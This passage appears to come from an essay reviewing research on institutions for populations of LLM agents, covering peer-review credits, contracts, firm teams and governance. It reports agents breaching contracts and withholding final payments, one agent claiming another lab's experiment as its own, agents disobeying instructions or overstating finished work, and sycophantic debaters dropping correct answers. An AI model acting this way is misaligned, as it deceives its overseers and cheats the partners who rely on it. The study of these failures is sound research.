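Peer review depends on reciprocity among researchers and on reviewers taking care even though almost nobody checks their work. Agents have no established professional obligations, so Törnberg would replace reciprocity with credits that operators earn by reviewing and use to submit papers. Papers that take more work to evaluate would require more credits. It makes sense to give the credits to operators rather than agents, since the models in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition didn't produce better work when competing for outcomes they preferred.

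The credits could supply enough reviews. If an operator's agents submit 1,000 papers a month and each paper needs three reviews, the operator has to supply 3,000 reviews a month. If the journal also has one in ten reviews reviewed, one in ten of those second reviews reviewed, and so on, the total rises only to about 3,333. But all these reviews could be superficial or miss the same mistake. Törnberg suggests recording each reviewer's judgment before the reviewers see one another's, which would at least stop them from copying. He also warns that credits can keep newcomers out, since a new operator would have to review before it could publish.

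*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes "Research City", a system of about ten thousand agents that relies on assigned roles and funding instead of reciprocity. Lead researchers compete for computing time, and three judge agents score each proposal separately on method, value for money and boldness. "Skeptics" can win funding to replicate other labs' results, so checking another lab's work doesn't have to be a favour. When one lab reported a way to train a language model with about 30% less computing, several others tested the underlying claim and reached different answers.

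An agent can write a proposal with very little effort, and one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. A more serious problem arose when an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, presented it as its own earlier work and cited its results. A reviewer who saw only the finished report would probably have missed this. The funded replications are encouraging, but they don't prove that the institutions work, because Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with simpler ways of organising the same agents.

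### Contracts performed in good faith

Companies often leave gaps in their contracts and trust each other to behave reasonably. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested whether agents would keep even explicit terms. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were told to maximise their own payoff while carrying out supply contracts over 11 simulated weeks. They broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, typically because it withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods.

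The agents broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. Telling them not to break a contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Even a program designed to comply broke 2.8% of its contracts, presumably through bad luck, so these rates are close to the lowest a well-meaning supplier can achieve. But agents given both instructions earned less, and as suppliers they earned much less than that program, so an operator would have a reason to leave the instructions out.

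Good faith also matters before a deal is complete. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a seller who can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. Once the seller has spent the money, though, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller is better off accepting than keeping a product nobody else wants.

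The table shows how often sellers adapted the product under different contracts. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment.

| Contract | People (%) | Agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 0 |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make a new offer | 67.2 | 0 |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9 | 100 |

The agents were right to be cautious, because buyer agents rarely offered enough to cover the cost of the adaptation. Their caution did not depend on an instruction to maximise profit, since removing that instruction changed almost nothing. Even a contract that the buyer could ignore seems to have given people some sense of what each side was owed, but it had no such effect on agents.

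Binding terms fixed the problem completely. Letting the seller name the price also fixed it, because every agent then adapted without any contract. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, similarly found that agents could cooperate better by negotiating contracts that software enforced than through ordinary trading. The drawback is that a contract that rules out renegotiation prevents the parties from cancelling orders and adjusting deals, which the businessmen Macaulay interviewed did all the time.

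### Teams inside a firm

A firm can't specify everything its employees should do, so it relies on them to take responsibility for problems, report honestly and object when a plan is bad. Agents work hard on what they are assigned, but are less dependable in these other ways. *Empty Commitments* cites research in which agents accepted instructions about how to work and then disobeyed them, or claimed to have finished more than they had.

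Agents may also be poor at trusting subordinates. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which people acting as employers often promised a bonus that the worker had to take on trust, while language models mostly chose incentives they could enforce. Enforceable incentives are prudent if the workers are agents too, but human workers may take them as a sign of distrust.

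Institutions that depend on dissent would probably fail first. Some developers have several agents debate a question, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that more sycophantic debaters agreed too early and more often missed the right answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this largely to post-training, which rewards helpfulness and discourages confrontation. It also cites evidence that debate can lower accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because agents abandon correct answers under peer pressure.

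Agents can evidently be agreeable in conversation and still act ruthlessly. The agents that were too polite to defend a correct answer in a debate were responding to somebody's opinion, whereas those that withheld a supplier's last payment had instructions to maximise a payoff. A firm shouldn't take a pleasant discussion among its agents as evidence that they will deal fairly or that they have examined a plan properly.

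Firms can partly replace dissent with procedure. Agents can write down their answers before discussion, and one agent can be assigned to find faults. In Research City, skeptics never exchange messages with the researchers whose work they check, which removes one source of pressure to agree. Putting one agent in charge of a product's safety has also helped teams, though not with every model.

| Institution | Motive it draws on | What agents supply | What would fail first | Possible replacement |
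|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions and markets | Informed self-interest | Mostly honest bids where honesty pays | Competition between sellers | Monitoring and fines for collusion |
| Self-governed commons | Restraint, readiness to sanction | Many proposals, unreliable restraint | Votes against a named member | Reserves, penalties agreed in advance |
| Peer review | Reciprocity, unchecked care | Plenty of output, care largely untested | Quality of reviews | Credits for operators, funded replication |
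| Contracts in good faith | Keeping one's word when breaking it pays | Performance while it pays | Final payments, unprotected investments | Binding terms, deposits |
| Teams inside a firm | Responsibility, willingness to object | Effort on assigned tasks | Dissent | One agent in charge, separate judgments |

### Copying institutions or testing them

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes copying human society much more completely. Ruan starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. He divides each of these four functions into the same four subfunctions, which gives 16 institutions for agents on the open internet. They include a legislature, courts and a form of kinship, in which the person who sets up an agent "raises" it before releasing it. He then checked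 for 64 finer functions in OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, and found at most 19% of them.

Such a list can reveal gaps a designer has overlooked, such as the lack of any appeal for an agent that has been wrongly punished. But the 19% depends on accepting the list, and Ruan calls the framework a heuristic rather than a claim that evidence could refute. Parsons could assume that people absorb their society's norms. Ruan can't assume this of agents, so he substitutes certificates, monitoring and deposits that operators lose if their agents misbehave. He concedes that a rich operator could put down a large deposit for a badly trained agent. Because the agent versions of these institutions rely on different motives from the human ones, the success of the human ones is weak evidence that the agent versions would work.

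Törnberg also borrows from human institutions, but treats what he borrows as hypotheses. He proposes seven principles:

1. Those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it.
2. Those with authority should answer for their decisions and face appeals.
3. Different functions should stay separate, such as judging whether a paper is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves.
4. Judgments should come from varied and independent sources.
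5. Institutions should reward criticism and correct their mistakes.
6. People should set the goals and let agents choose how to pursue them.
7. Institutions should revise their own rules as they learn.

He would test them by running matched populations of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules. One population might review papers voluntarily while another needed credits to publish. Researchers could plant errors in some papers and count how many each population caught. They would separately measure whether the agents stuck to their authorised goals, because a population could improve at science while becoming more likely to exceed its limits.

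Nobody could do this properly with human journals, because journals with different rules attract different researchers. Chupilkin tried a smaller version of the idea by varying only the trading rules in markets. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that puts five of his principles into practice, but he hasn't yet reported a comparison. Any result might hold only for the models tested, though researchers could repeat the experiment with new models far more easily than they could rerun a decade of human science.

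### When people are members too

People judge one another partly by manners, which are a less reliable guide in institutions that include both people and agents. A supplier who apologises warmly for a late delivery gives some evidence, though not much, that they care about the relationship. An agent's apology is weaker evidence, because post-training makes most agents polite whatever their operators have told them to do.

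The supplier game shows how expensive this mistake could be. Without a contract, 41.5% of human sellers adapted the product. A person who adapted it for one of the buyer agents and received the usual offer of $1,000 or less would lose at least $7,000.

People seem somewhat wary of agents, however. Hoshino and colleagues describe experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 people played games such as the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Those who knew they were playing a language model trusted and cooperated less than those who were playing a person. Misplaced trust is therefore more likely where people don't know they are dealing with an agent, or forget it over months of friendly messages. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help, but it would also reduce cooperation with trustworthy agents.

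People can also take advantage of agents. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites findings that models tend to concede in negotiations where a person would hold out, and that people can exploit them just by persisting. A hospital that sends an agent to bargain with an experienced salesperson may need to set limits that the agent can't relax, however often the salesperson asks.

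Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna are working on a different remedy in a project at the Centre for Human Progress. They suggest that people may find agents easier to predict and trust if the agents reason about norms as people do. For example, if a supplier's warehouse floods, a person can usually tell which deadlines a reasonable partner would waive, and it would help if an agent made the same judgment.

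This argument is persuasive only if the reasoning governs what the agent does. An agent that reasoned like a decent person and then withheld the last payment would be harder to deal with than an openly selfish one, because people would wrongly expect it to pay. Even the reasoning isn't fully stable yet. In a test the project cites, four leading models changed their moral judgments in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

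Levine and Muthukrishna plan to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test which human mechanisms help groups of agents cooperate. They don't assume that a norm is good because people have it or because agents settle on it. They mention one standard, contractualism, which judges a rule by whether the people it affects could agree to it. A price agreement between two courteous agents would fail that test because their customers would not accept it.
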